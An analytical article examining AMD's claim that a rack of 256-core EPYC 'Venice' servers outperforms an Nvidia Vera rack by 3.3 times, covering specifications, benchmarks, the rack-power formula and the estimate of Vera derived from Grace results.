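# AMD's 256-core EPYC "Venice" processor and its performance claims against Nvidia's Vera

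## The two processors and the measures used to compare them

Venice is AMD's sixth generation of EPYC server processors, and Vera is its rival Nvidia's server processor for AI data centres. In *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*, posted on its website on June 9, 2026, AMD claimed that a rack of 256-core Venice servers does 3.3 times the work of a rack of Vera servers. AMD calculated that figure from other results. When it launched Venice in July, AMD claimed up to 1.7 times the AI performance of its previous generation, a figure it measured in its own tests.

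Both companies aim these chips at AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls on other software. The model usually runs on GPUs, the highly parallel chips that do most AI computing, while much of the other work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, the model writes a command on a GPU. A CPU then opens the files, compiles the code and runs the tests inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. The output goes back to the GPU and the loop starts again. AMD's white paper on the new processors (2026) lists tool calls, code interpreters, retrieval services, policy checks and storage services among the tasks that commonly fall to CPUs. AMD also divided an agent's workflow into eight steps and found that most of them run on the CPU, according to ITdaily's *AMD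 Epyc Venice*.

At the launch, AMD divided this work into three jobs: running the sandboxes, keeping GPUs supplied with data, and running the databases, storage and application services that agents use. The 3.3x figure mostly concerns the third job. AMD based it on standard tests of web serving, databases and similar workloads, and noted that the set does not model a complete agent.

### From core to rack

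A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. Server chips have dozens or hundreds of cores working in parallel. Each core in Venice and in Vera has two hardware threads, so it can take in two streams of instructions at once. A second thread adds much less than a second core would, because it only uses capacity that the first leaves idle, for instance while waiting for data from memory. AMD puts the gain at 30 to 50 percent on the stop-and-start Python code that agents produce, ITdaily reports. Nvidia's variant, called Spatial Multithreading, partitions a core's key resources between the two threads so that performance stays more predictable under heavy load, according to the company's datasheet.

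A socket holds one processor on the circuit board, so "per socket" means per processor. A node is one server. A rack is a cabinet of nodes that share power and cooling, and the power supply often limits how many nodes it can hold. In its June calculation, AMD assumed two processors per node (2P) and 100 kilowatts per rack. Rack-level performance is the number of nodes that fit within that power budget multiplied by the performance of one node. If a node does 50 percent more work but also draws 50 percent more power, rack-level performance stays the same because a third fewer nodes fit.

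Thermal design power, or TDP, is a processor's rated power in watts, which engineers use to plan cooling and power supply. Starting with Venice, AMD calls its rating Default CPU Power, which its product brochure defines as the total power of the compute and input/output dies at a stated performance target. Neither rating covers the whole server, which also needs power for memory, networking and cooling. Buyers can set Vera anywhere from 250 to 450 watts, and AMD's Madhu Rangarajan told ITdaily that some customers will cap the 600-watt Venice at 400. The size of one processor's lead over the other may well change with these settings.

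### Venice and Vera

The 256-core Venice is the EPYC 9996. AMD's specification page lists it with 512 threads, a 600-watt rating, a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a peak of 4.1 GHz. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 2-nanometre process, according to AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026).

The 256-core Venice combines several pieces of silicon, called dies. XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* reports eight compute dies, each with 32 cores and 128 MB of level-3 cache, fast on-chip memory that reduces how often the cores must use slower main memory. The cache totals 1,024 MB, or 4 MB per core, twice as much per core as in the previous generation's dense chips. The cores are Zen 6c, a compact version of AMD's Zen 6 design that takes less space and power and runs at lower clock speeds. Venice models with the standard Zen 6 core have at most 96 cores, but the fastest of them reach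 5 GHz.

The EPYC 9996 has sixteen memory channels. Their combined bandwidth is 1,024 GB/s with ordinary server modules and 1,638 GB/s with MRDIMMs, a newer type that interleaves data from two sets of memory chips. AMD advertises the MRDIMM figure, rounded to "1.6 TB/s".

AMD declared Venice generally available on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026). Two days later, Gibson's *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors* (2026) relayed AMD's statement that all leading server vendors were shipping systems. Microsoft's Azure instances were still in preview, and Oracle's cloud instances were not yet available. The November release covers models for the large SP7 socket, including the EPYC 9996. Smaller models for the SP8 socket follow in the first half of 2027. The EPYC 9996 has a list price of $14,904 per chip in orders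 of a thousand. TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026) described the prices as not yet final when the price list came out in late September, but AMD's page now lists the same price.

Vera has far fewer cores than Venice but gives each one more resources. NVIDIA lists 88 cores of its own Olympus design, 176 threads, 164 MB of level-3 cache and up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory. Peak memory bandwidth is 1.2 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware. Vera's predecessor, Grace, had 72 cores with one thread each and up to 512 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to ServeTheHome's side-by-side table. AMD's June estimate of Vera starts from Grace. Vera uses the Arm instruction set, whereas AMD and Intel chips use x86, so a company moving from x86 to Vera has to rebuild and retest its software.

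Nvidia offers Vera as a standalone chip, in a rack of 256 Vera processors, and on a module that pairs one Vera with two Rubin GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. Vera was in full production in March 2026, with delivery to partners due in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs*. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports that Vera had still not shipped when Venice launched in July.

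Nearly every comparison uses two older chips as reference points: AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, from the previous generation (Turin), and Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. The Intel figures below come from AMD's brochure, and the per-core rows are each chip's totals divided by its core count.

| | EPYC 9996 (Venice) | EPYC 9965 (Turin) | Vera | Xeon 6980P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | AMD | AMD | Nvidia | Intel |
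| Cores / threads | 256 / 512 | 192 / 384 | 88 / 176 | 128 / 256 |
| Rated power | 600 W | 500 W | 250–450 W | 500 W |
| Rated power per core | 2.3 W | 2.6 W | 5.1 W at the top setting | 3.9 W |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 614 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 845 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per core | 6.4 GB/s | 3.2 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s |
| List price | $14,904 | $11,988 | none public as of July 2026 | $13,955 |
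| Availability | general since November 2026 | since October 2024 | due to partners in the second half of 2026 | line launched in 2024 |

AMD's specification page lists Turin's memory bandwidth as 614 GB/s, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* gives 576 GB/s. The same twelve channels would deliver the lower figure with slightly slower memory.

Venice has almost three times as many cores as Vera, but the per-core rows show that each Vera core, at the top setting, has more than twice the power and twice the memory bandwidth of a core in the EPYC 9996.

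### Throughput and per-core speed

Throughput is the total work a processor finishes in a given time with all its cores busy. Per-core speed is how much of that work one core does. A chip can be ahead on one measure and behind on the other. For example, a chip with 100 cores that each finish 10 tasks a second completes 1,000 tasks a second, while a chip with 250 cores that each finish 6 completes 1,500. The second chip has 50% higher throughput, but a single task takes a sixth of a second on it, compared with a tenth of a second on the first.

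Nvidia and AMD each emphasize the measure that suits their own design. Nvidia argues in its datasheet that sandboxed code, compilers and database queries run between one step of the model and the next, so a faster core shortens the wait for the user and for the expensive GPU. AMD argues in the June post that the supporting services grow with the number of agents running at once, so the total work that fits in a rack matters most. These arguments are compatible because an operator with thousands of mostly idle agents needs more capacity, while one whose GPUs wait for test runs to finish needs faster cores.

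AMD also makes per-core claims against Vera, but not for the 256-core model. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026), which sets out the June calculation, gives per-core estimates for the 64-core and 96-core Venice models and the 3.3x rack figure for the 256-core model. No single Venice model has both advantages in AMD's claims, so a buyer has to choose between them.

### SPECrate, compilers and the geometric mean

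These comparisons most often use SPECrate 2017 Integer, a benchmark from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium. It consists of ten real programs that work mainly with whole numbers, including a compiler, a video encoder, a data compressor and a chess engine. The tester runs many copies of one program at once, often one per hardware thread, and times how long they all take. The result for that program is the number of copies multiplied by the ratio of a fixed reference time to the measured time. SPECrate therefore measures throughput, and more cores generally raise the score. Dividing the score by the number of cores gives a per-core figure for a fully loaded chip, which can be much lower than one core's performance when the rest of the chip is idle.

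SPEC distributes the programs as source code, which the tester must translate into machine instructions with a compiler. Compilers differ in how well they reorder instructions, use a chip's wide arithmetic units and arrange data in memory, so the same processor can score quite differently depending on the compiler. AMD tunes its own compiler, AOCC, for its chips, while GCC is a free compiler that supports both x86 and Arm. StorageReview found two figures for AMD's per-core lead over Vera in the launch material. The lead was about 1.2 times with GCC 15.2 used for both chips, and 1.7 times in a calculation that used AOCC for AMD's chip. The second calculation also used a different edition of the benchmark, so the compiler accounts for some unknown part of the gap.

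The newer edition, SPEC CPU 2026, uses a different scale, so only ratios between scores from the same edition are meaningful. AMD estimates that a server with two EPYC 9996 chips scores 4,900 on the 2017 suite and 2,070 on the 2026 suite. In SPEC's terms, an estimate is a score that the vendor quotes without a published SPEC result behind it. The 3,240 that AMD cites for two Turin chips is a published result, with the test configuration open to inspection.

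SPEC and AMD both combine several test results into one number using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of n numbers multiplied together. If one chip is 2 times as fast as another on the first test and 8 times as fast on the second, the geometric mean is the square root of 16, which is 4, while the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean suits ratios because the comparison comes out the same whichever chip is the baseline. With the faster chip as the baseline, the slower chip's ratios are 1/2 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, the inverse of 4, but their ordinary average is about 0.31, which would make the faster chip only 3.2 times as fast rather than 5. The geometric mean counts every test equally, so it does not reflect a particular buyer's mix of work.

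### Claims and tests, May to November 2026

- **May 26:** Phoronix, a site that covers Linux hardware, published tests of a Vera system, run under tight limits set by Nvidia, according to HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera*.
- **June 9:** AMD published the 3.3x rack claim; its methodology document carries the same month's date.
- **July, launch week:** Nvidia published its first SPEC CPU 2026 results for Vera.
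- **Late July:** AMD launched Venice at its Advancing AI event, with the measured 1.7x result and new estimates against Vera dated July 22.
- **September:** AMD issued its white paper on the architecture and performance of Venice.
- **Late September:** Full specifications and a price list came out, from $700 to $14,904.
- **November 10:** AMD announced general availability of the SP7 models, including the EPYC 9996.

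## How AMD calculated the 3.3x rack figure

AMD did not run a rack of servers to get this number. AMD multiplied two estimates:

rack performance = number of nodes within 100 kW × performance of one node

AMD gets the number of nodes in a rack by dividing 100 kW by the power of one node. The 100 kW cancels out when AMD divides one rack's result by another's, so a power budget of 50 or 200 kW would give the same 3.3x, apart from rounding to whole nodes. The ratio therefore compares each node's work divided by its power, so HotHardware's description of AMD's figures as performance per watt is accurate for this calculation.

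AMD justifies comparing racks by saying that customers face limits on power, cooling and floor space, but of these limits, its formula includes only power. A buyer who runs out of space or money before power would need a different calculation.

### Node power and nodes per rack

AMD set the power of a Vera node at 1.00 and expressed the power of other nodes as multiples of it. In the rows below, the first comes from the footnotes to AMD's July infographic, the second is derived from the first, and the last two are AMD's June figures.

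| | Vera | Xeon 6980P | Turin | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power of one processor | 450 W | 500 W | 500 W | 600 W |
| Two processors, relative to Vera | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Whole node, relative to Vera | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Nodes per rack, relative to Vera | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Each figure in the last row is 1 divided by the figure above it. A Venice node draws 41 percent more power than a Vera node, so the same power budget can run 29 percent fewer Venice nodes.

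AMD calculated the node-power figures from the processors' TDPs and estimates for the other components. It published neither those estimates nor any absolute watts for a node, so nobody outside the company can check them directly. The second row of the table allows a rough check. AMD's figures for the Intel and AMD nodes are about 6 percent higher than the processors' TDPs alone would give, so the component estimates lowered the results for AMD's own chips. If AMD had used only the TDPs, Venice's 3.3x would have been about 3.5x.

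Memory probably explains part of the difference. In his Phoronix review, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, Larabel (2026) wrote that Vera's LPDDR5X memory uses around 50 watts or less. The other three chips use standard server memory modules.

In July AMD published power figures in watts, but for different rack designs. It estimated 185 kW for a rack of 256 Vera processors and 144 kW for a rack of 192 Turin processors, counting memory, other components and a 15 percent allowance for losses. That is about 1,446 watts per pair of Vera processors and 1,500 watts per pair of Turin processors. The ratio is 1.04, compared with the 1.18 AMD assumed in June. Using the July ratio would raise Turin's lead over Vera from 2.37x to about 2.7x. The July racks put up to eight processors in each sled, so the two ratios need not match, but nothing in the July figures suggests that AMD skewed the June node power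 in its own favour. The July footnote uses a 400-watt setting for Venice, so it can't be used to check the 1.41 figure.

Using rated power weakens all four columns, because it is not the power a server draws while it serves web pages or runs a database. AMD (2024) used a better method against Grace, comparing results from SPECpower, a benchmark that records both a server's power and its work. The June calculation contains no such measurement for any of the chips.

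### The six workloads

The other half of the formula is the performance of one node, which AMD took from six benchmarks. AMD did not have a Vera, so it estimated Vera's performance by multiplying its 2024 results for Grace by 1.63, a factor based on Phoronix's tests. The set-up of the 2024 Grace tests therefore affects the 2026 claim.

SPECrate 2017 Integer represents general computing. The server-side Java workload is based on SPECjbb2015, a benchmark that simulates a retailer's computer system handling till transactions, online purchases and data analysis. AMD used the server's maximum throughput. SPECjbb also gives a stricter score, which counts only throughput within limits on response time. In AMD's 2024 comparison, a server with two 128-core EPYC 9754 chips scored 3.6 times as high as Grace on maximum throughput and about 6.3 times as high on the stricter score, so AMD could have chosen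 a measure on which Grace looked much worse.

NGINX is a widely used web server. In this test, a load generator called wrk opens 400 connections to each copy of NGINX and repeatedly requests a small file for 90 seconds. The score is the number of requests answered per second.

Redis and Memcached both keep data in main memory, where programs can reach it quickly. Redis stores key-value pairs, and an agent system can use it to hold session state. AMD's Redis test reads and writes 1,000-byte items. Memcached typically holds the results of earlier database queries so that an application does not have to repeat them. AMD's Memcached test makes ten reads for every write.

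TPROC-C represents transactional databases, which record orders, payments and similar events. The HammerDB tool sends simulated orders to MySQL, a common open-source database, and counts how many new orders MySQL completes per minute. TPROC-C is based on the industry's official TPC-C benchmark but does not follow all of its rules, so their scores are not comparable.

AMD ran many separate copies of these programs on each server. On the 144 cores of the Grace module, it ran 18 copies of NGINX, Redis or Memcached with eight cores each, and nine virtual machines, each running a MySQL database. For NGINX, Redis and Memcached, AMD ran the program that sends requests on the same machine as the one that answers them, which isolates the processor because no request has to cross a network.

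### The results

AMD multiplied each node result by the relative number of nodes to get these rack-level figures. The last column shows Venice's rack figure multiplied by 1.41, which converts it back to a single-node figure.

| Workload | Vera rack | Xeon 6980P rack | Turin rack | Venice rack | One Venice node relative to one Vera node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 Integer | 1 (est.) | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 (est.) | 3.38 |
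| Server-side Java | 1 | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 5.30 |
| Web serving (NGINX) | 1 | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 4.65 |
| Key-value store (Redis) | 1 | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 | 4.37 |
| In-memory caching (Memcached) | 1 | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
| Relational database (TPROC-C) | 1 | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 | 5.71 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 4.65 |

AMD's 3.3x figure matches the table. Venice's six rack figures multiply to about 1,297, and their geometric mean is the sixth root of that, or 3.30. The lead doesn't depend on any single benchmark. The mean would be 3.17 without the database test, Venice's best result, and 3.52 without SPECrate, its worst.

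That stability offers limited reassurance because the rows share their inputs. AMD marks only two cells as estimates, but every number in the table is a multiple of an estimated Vera result. If Vera is 20 percent faster than AMD assumed on all six workloads, the average falls from 3.30 to 2.75. The Venice results also share an input. Venice's figure is 1.39 times Turin's in the NGINX, Redis, Memcached and database rows, so AMD evidently applied one multiplier to Turin's results, in line with its projection of about 1.7 times the performance per node. Only the comparison between Turin and the Xeon avoids both estimates, and there Turin's result is about 1.6 times the Xeon's.

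Readers cannot rebuild most of the table from AMD's sources. AMD links to a single post for its data on Grace, the Xeon and Turin, but that July 2024 post compares Grace only with fourth-generation EPYC chips and has no Xeon or Turin results.

The SPECrate row is easier to check. AMD listed scores of 4,900 for Venice, 3,240 for Turin, 2,510 for the Xeon (a published result) and 1,459 for Vera (an estimate). Dividing each score by Vera's and then by relative node power gives 1.46 for the Xeon and 2.38 for Venice, very close to the June figures. For Turin it gives 1.88, well above the 1.60 in the table. AMD may have used an older, lower Turin score. Using 1.88 would raise Turin's mean only from 2.37 to 2.44 and leave Venice's 3.30 unchanged.

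The June document also contains a more awkward mismatch between its own figures. In a separate comparison of per-core speed, AMD estimates that a server with two 96-core Venice chips scores 1.21 times as much as a Vera server on SPECrate. If Vera scores 1,459, the Venice server would score about 1,765. But in 2024 AMD cited a published score of 1,800 for a server with two 96-core chips from two generations before Venice. AMD is unlikely to expect its new chip to be slower than that, so it seems to have used either a higher score for Vera in the per-core comparison or a less favourable compiler for Venice. Using either in the rack table would lower Venice's figure of 2.40.

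### From the rack back to the node

The rack ratio of 3.30 understates the per-server advantage that AMD assumes for Venice, because the comparison gives Vera 1.41 times as many nodes. For web serving, where the rack ratio equals the overall mean of 3.30, AMD assumes that one Venice node answers as many requests as 4.65 Vera nodes (3.30 × 1.41).

If a Vera node draws 1,446 watts, as estimated in July, 100 kW powers 69 of them. A Venice node would draw about 2,040 watts, so the same 100 kW would power 49. If a Vera node's output is 1 unit and a Venice node's is 4.65, the Vera rack delivers 69 units and the Venice rack delivers 49 × 4.65, or about 228, which is 3.3 times as much.

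Core counts explain only part of the 4.65. Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon*, an analyst's commentary on the June post, argues that AMD's lead follows almost directly from the number of cores, since the benchmarks are highly parallel. But a Venice node has only 2.9 times as many cores as a Vera node, so AMD must also expect each Venice core to serve about 1.6 times as many requests as a Vera core. The same division gives almost 2 times for the database test and only 1.16 for SPECrate. These are large advantages for compact cores rated at less than half the power of Vera's. They could be real for these programs, or AMD's estimate of Vera could be too low for server software, which would inflate five of the six rows.

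AMD's later measurements also cast doubt on the web-serving row. The June table implies that a Venice node serves about 1.66 times as many requests as a Turin node. When AMD tested NGINX on single processors in July, the EPYC 9996 handled 28.8 million requests per second and the 192-core Turin chip 24.3 million, a ratio of only 1.18. Using that ratio in the June formula would lower Venice's web-serving figure from 3.30 to about 2.35, slightly below Turin's, because a Venice node draws about 1.2 times as much power as a Turin node. The overall mean would fall to about 3.1. The two sets of results are not exactly comparable, since AMD's June figures are for two-processor servers, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

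### Multiplying one node into a rack

Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* objects to the multiplication itself, arguing that node performance does not scale linearly because interconnects, heat and power become limiting factors in a larger system.

The interconnect matters more when nodes have to exchange data often. In a weather simulation that runs across many servers, each server needs its neighbours' results before it can compute the next step, and the waiting grows as the system does. In web serving, by contrast, a load balancer sends each request to one node, which can usually answer without data from the others, so twice as many nodes can handle roughly twice as many requests. Operators can divide a cache the same way by giving each node its own share of the keys. AMD's benchmarks already work like this inside a single server, where many copies run side by side.

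Linear scaling is a reasonable approximation for these workloads. For the database row, AMD tested many small, independent databases, which suits a cloud provider with many customers or an operator who gives each group of agents its own database. AMD's method would overstate the rack performance of either chip for one large database spread over many nodes, because such a database has to keep its copies consistent.

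Any loss that affects both racks equally also cancels out of the 3.3x, so the objection matters only where one rack loses more than the other, and that could be either rack. Venice needs fewer nodes for the same power, which helps when coordination overhead grows with the number of nodes. But each Venice node would have to move 4.65 times as much web traffic as a Vera node. At the 28.8 million requests per second that AMD measured on one processor, responses of just one kilobyte would add up to about 230 gigabits per second, or 460 for a two-processor node. AMD kept network traffic out of that test, as it had in 2024. Network cards and switches for this load cost money and draw power, and AMD does not disclose what it allowed for them in June. Real web applications would strain the network less than this, because they do more work per request than returning a small file.

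Power and heat are weaker grounds for the objection. The formula already accounts for power, and since nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, two 100 kW racks need about the same amount of cooling. Cooling individual chips can still be difficult, because each Venice processor uses up to 600 watts in one package and has to slow down if the cooling cannot keep up. AMD assumes that every node in the rack runs as fast as a single well-cooled one.

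### Benchmarks as proxies for agents

The choice of workloads limits the claim more than the scaling does. AMD calls the six benchmarks proxies for the services that agents depend on. HotHardware considered only the Redis test related to AI, which seems too strict, since agents do use web servers and databases. But none of the six runs an agent's code in a sandbox, and all of them measure throughput rather than the time one agent waits for an answer. In July, AMD added benchmarks for document search and for tool commands replayed from real agent sessions.

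Futurum Group also criticises AMD's choice of Intel chip. AMD used the 128-core Xeon 6980P, although Intel's Xeon 6+ line goes up to 288 smaller cores and is designed for this kind of dense rack. Futurum Group concludes that AMD picked the Intel part that loses. This does not affect the ratio between Venice and Vera, but it weakens the four-way chart's impression of a general AMD lead.

AMD describes the results as a "directional comparison rather than direct measured rack benchmarks", and warns in a footnote to the June post that deployed systems may perform differently. But it kept using the calculation after it had working Venice chips to test. In the July infographic, AMD calls its processors "the best server CPUs for the agentic era", and the footnote to that phrase cites the June model.

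## How AMD estimated Vera's speed without testing it

AMD estimated Vera's speed by scaling Grace results by a factor of 1.63, Vera's average gain over Grace in the review Phoronix published on May 26, 2026. AMD gives the same factor for all six workloads. The Grace results are for the Grace Superchip, a module with two 72-core processors, so the estimates represent a server with two Vera processors.

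### The Phoronix review

TechSpot and other outlets reported that Nvidia hosted the tests and restricted them. Phoronix founder Larabel writes that Nvidia invited him to its Santa Clara headquarters months before Vera was due to ship in volume. He used Ubuntu 24.04 with a patched Linux 6.18 kernel and GCC 16.1, the first version of the compiler that can optimise code for Vera's cores.

Nvidia asked Larabel to run only workloads relevant to Vera's intended uses in the data centre, as he explains in a passage reproduced in erek's forum thread *NVIDIA "Vera" CPU Benchmarked*. Nvidia also ruled out power measurements, and the hardware was an early pre-production unit, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. Larabel still had no power data three weeks later, when he reused the May results in *How NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Compares To The Ampere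 Altra Max* (2026).

Nvidia restricted which tests Larabel could run but did not supply its own. The tests covered code compilation, memory bandwidth, AV1 video encoding, Python, Java, file compression, the LuaJIT scripting engine and some databases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* notes that Larabel called them a small subset of what he would normally run, but that he already used them on other server chips.

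The review's comparisons included a 128-core EPYC, although HotHardware wrote that they used a 64-core model and not AMD's fastest 128-core chip. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site that erek quotes, lists three EPYC models in the review: the 128-core 9755, the 64-core 9575F and the 48-core 9475F. It also lists systems with one and two Intel Xeon 6980Ps. HotHardware's mistake may come from the review's headline average, which compares Vera with the 64-core chip. HotHardware does seem to be right that the review left out the 192-core EPYC 9965, the Turin model in AMD's rack comparison.

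Mujtaba reports that, on the geometric mean of all tests, Vera was 63 percent faster than a 72-core Grace, 10 percent faster than the EPYC 9575F and 55 percent faster than the Xeon 6980P. NVIDIA, which rounds the gain over Grace to 1.6x, confirms that Phoronix tested a single Vera.

The 9575F had the highest score of the EPYC chips on this average, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike*. It therefore beat the 9755, which is from the same generation but has 128 cores, twice as many. Many of the tests evidently depend more on memory or the speed of each core than on the number of cores. A few large wins also raised Vera's average. Tom's Hardware singles out LuaJIT, the ClickHouse database and the Renaissance suite of Java programs, and adds that Vera did not finish first in most tests.

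### The Grace results

AMD's methodology document links to a July 2024 post (AMD, 2024) for its Grace data. AMD ran four of the six tests and took the results of the other two from elsewhere.

| Workload | Source of the Grace result | Date | Main software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 Integer | Nvidia's own estimate of 740 | cited in May 2024 | not stated |
| Server-side Java | published SPEC result | July 2024 | Java 22 |
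| NGINX | AMD test | left blank by AMD | NGINX 1.18.0 |
| Redis | AMD test | March 28, 2024 | Redis 7.0.11 |
| Memcached | AMD test | April 2, 2024 | Memcached 1.6.14 |
| TPROC-C | AMD test | April 4, 2024 | MySQL 8.0.37 |

The Grace tests were about two years old when AMD built its model on them, and some of the software was older. NGINX 1.18.0 dates from April 2020, and AMD's own four tests ran on the Linux 5.15 kernel, which dates from 2021.

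There are reasons to think newer software would have helped Grace more than the EPYC chips, in which case the old versions skewed the comparison. AMD reported in the same post that several scientific programs failed to compile or crashed on Grace, a sign that Arm software was less mature at the time. For its scientific tests, AMD also gave Grace a Linux kernel that manages memory in 64-kilobyte blocks, which can speed up programs with large amounts of data. It ran the four server tests on Ubuntu's generic kernel, which uses 4-kilobyte blocks.

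The SPECrate row does not follow AMD's stated method. Multiplying the Grace score of 740 by 1.63 gives 1,206 for two Veras, but the June figures for Venice and the Xeon match AMD's later estimate of 1,459. AMD must have started from a Grace score of about 895 or used a factor of about 1.97. Either choice raised Vera's estimated score and reduced Venice's SPECrate lead from 2.90 times to 2.40 times.

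Turin's figure of 1.60 in that row remains unexplained. In an AMD presentation hosted by Red Hat, it takes 127 Turin servers to reach a combined score of 391,000, or about 3,080 each. That score is lower than the 3,240 AMD cites elsewhere, but it would still put Turin at 1.79.

AMD's older chips provide a check on the Grace results in the other rows. In AMD's June table, a Turin rack is 2.49 times as fast as a Vera rack on Memcached. Multiplying that by 1.18 to convert from racks to single servers, and by 1.63 to convert from Vera to Grace, implies that a Turin server is 4.8 times as fast as Grace. In 2024 AMD measured a server with two EPYC 9754s, 128-core chips from the generation before Turin, at 2.26 times the speed of Grace. The Turin server, which has 1.5 times as many cores as the older one, would therefore be 2.1 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.6 for Java, 1.8 for NGINX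 and 1.9 for Redis. These gains are large for one generation but believable.

The figure it gives for the database test, 2.6, is hard to believe. The 2024 results may explain it. One EPYC 9754 was 1.58 times as fast as Grace on TPROC-C, and two were only 2.16 times as fast. In the other five tests the second processor roughly doubled the result, so something else must have limited the database server. It may have been storage, because AMD ran 32 virtual machines on six drives, the same number it had used for 16. AMD apparently removed this limit before it tested Turin. If the second 9754 had doubled the database result too, Turin's gain over the older server would be 1.8, in line with NGINX.

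It is unclear whether a similar limit affected Grace, whose server had two drives for nine virtual machines. If it did, and AMD kept the 2024 result, the estimate for Vera is too low by the same proportion, because it is Grace's result multiplied by 1.63. For example, if Grace could have processed 1.5 times as many orders without the limit, Venice's database lead would fall from 4.05x to 2.70x, and its average lead across all six workloads from 3.30x to 3.08x.

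AMD may also have used newer Grace results that it did not publish. The 2024 post lacks the promised Turin and Xeon data, so the link could point to the wrong post.

### What the multiplier assumes

Using 1.63 this way assumes that a gain measured on one set of programs holds for another. Accounts of the Phoronix review mention compilers, video encoders and ClickHouse, but not NGINX, Redis, Memcached or MySQL. Vera's improvements over Grace are also uneven. It has 1.22 times as many cores but about 2.3 times the memory bandwidth, and each core runs two threads instead of one. A program that only benefits from the extra cores might gain 20 percent, while one limited by memory bandwidth could more than double its speed.

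The second thread matters especially for web servers, caches and databases, which often wait for data. AMD's EPYC chips had a second thread per core in the 2024 tests, but Grace did not. Vera has one too, but the estimate includes its benefit only to the extent that it sped up Phoronix's programs.

AMD also seems to have applied a gain measured on single processors to a pair. Phoronix compared one Vera with one 72-core Grace, according to descriptions from Nvidia and Mujtaba, whereas AMD started from a module with two Graces. This works if adding a second processor improves Vera's performance by the same proportion as Grace's. If Phoronix had tested the two-processor module instead, 1.63 would compare one Vera with two Graces, and AMD would have underestimated Vera by about half.

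If the 72-core description is right, this is probably the method's smallest problem, because AMD's workloads mostly consist of many separate copies of a program, which spread easily over two processors. Results nearly doubled in five of the six 2024 tests. Some programs in the review did scale badly across processors, however, and TechPowerUp notes that the single Vera beat systems with two chips.

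AMD's larger assumption is that the average speedup applies to each individual workload. A geometric mean of 1.63 could come from ten programs that all gained 63 percent, or from five that gained 20 percent and five that gained about 120 percent. By using 1.63 for every workload, AMD assumes that Vera has the same relative strengths and weaknesses as Grace. Compared with a single EPYC 9754, Grace did worst on Java and the database and best on Redis and Memcached. The estimated Vera therefore does worst against Venice on Java and the database.

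Phoronix's measurements suggest the opposite, since a Java suite and the ClickHouse database were among Vera's biggest wins, but they aren't conclusive. ClickHouse scans large tables to answer analytical questions, which benefits from high memory bandwidth, while TPROC-C processes many small orders. A participant in erek's forum thread also observed that Grace did well in some of the tests where Vera excelled, so Vera's gain over Grace in those tests may not have been above average.

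### The implied speed of one core

One way to test the estimate is to work out the speed per core it implies. By AMD's figures, 100 kW powers about 2.06 times as many cores with Venice as with Vera, and 1.85 times as many with Turin. Dividing the rack results by these ratios gives the per-core leads below, which AMD did not publish.

| Workload | Turin core relative to Vera core | Venice core relative to Vera core |
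|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 Integer | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Server-side Java | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| NGINX | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Redis | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| Memcached | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| TPROC-C | 1.57 | 1.96 |

The Turin column is the more useful check because Turin was already on sale, so its performance did not have to be projected. A Turin core does 14 percent less work than a Vera core on SPECrate but 21 to 58 percent more on the five server workloads. The Turin cores are the compact cores of a 192-core chip, and each has about half the rated power of a Vera core at Vera's top setting.

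Phoronix found Vera's cores among the fastest in its tests. PC Gamer reports that Vera did nearly 20 percent better per core than any x86 chip in 7-Zip, a file compressor. According to Tom's Hardware, only the EPYC 9575F beat Vera per core in a build of Gem5, a program that simulates computer hardware, and Vera came first in a build of the Linux kernel. Nvidia says Vera's per-core performance in the kernel build is twice that of a 128-core processor it does not name.

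The 7-Zip result fits AMD's SPECrate row fairly well. If Vera's core is nearly 20 percent ahead of the fastest x86 core in the review, that x86 core does about 0.85 times as much work as Vera's, and a slower compact core should do less. Turin's figure in the table is 0.86, and SPECrate contains similar programs, including a compressor and a compiler.

The server rows are much harder to reconcile with these measurements. On average, Vera was at least 10 percent faster than the 128-core EPYC 9755, because it led the higher-scoring 9575F by that much. Per core, Vera did at least 1.6 times as much work as the 9755. AMD's June average implies the opposite, with a compact Turin core doing 1.28 times as much work as a Vera core. Part of this contradiction comes from dividing by core count, because programs that leave many cores idle lower the per-core result of a 128-core chip. Idle cores explain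 the 7-Zip and kernel results much less easily, since both tasks split well into parallel work.

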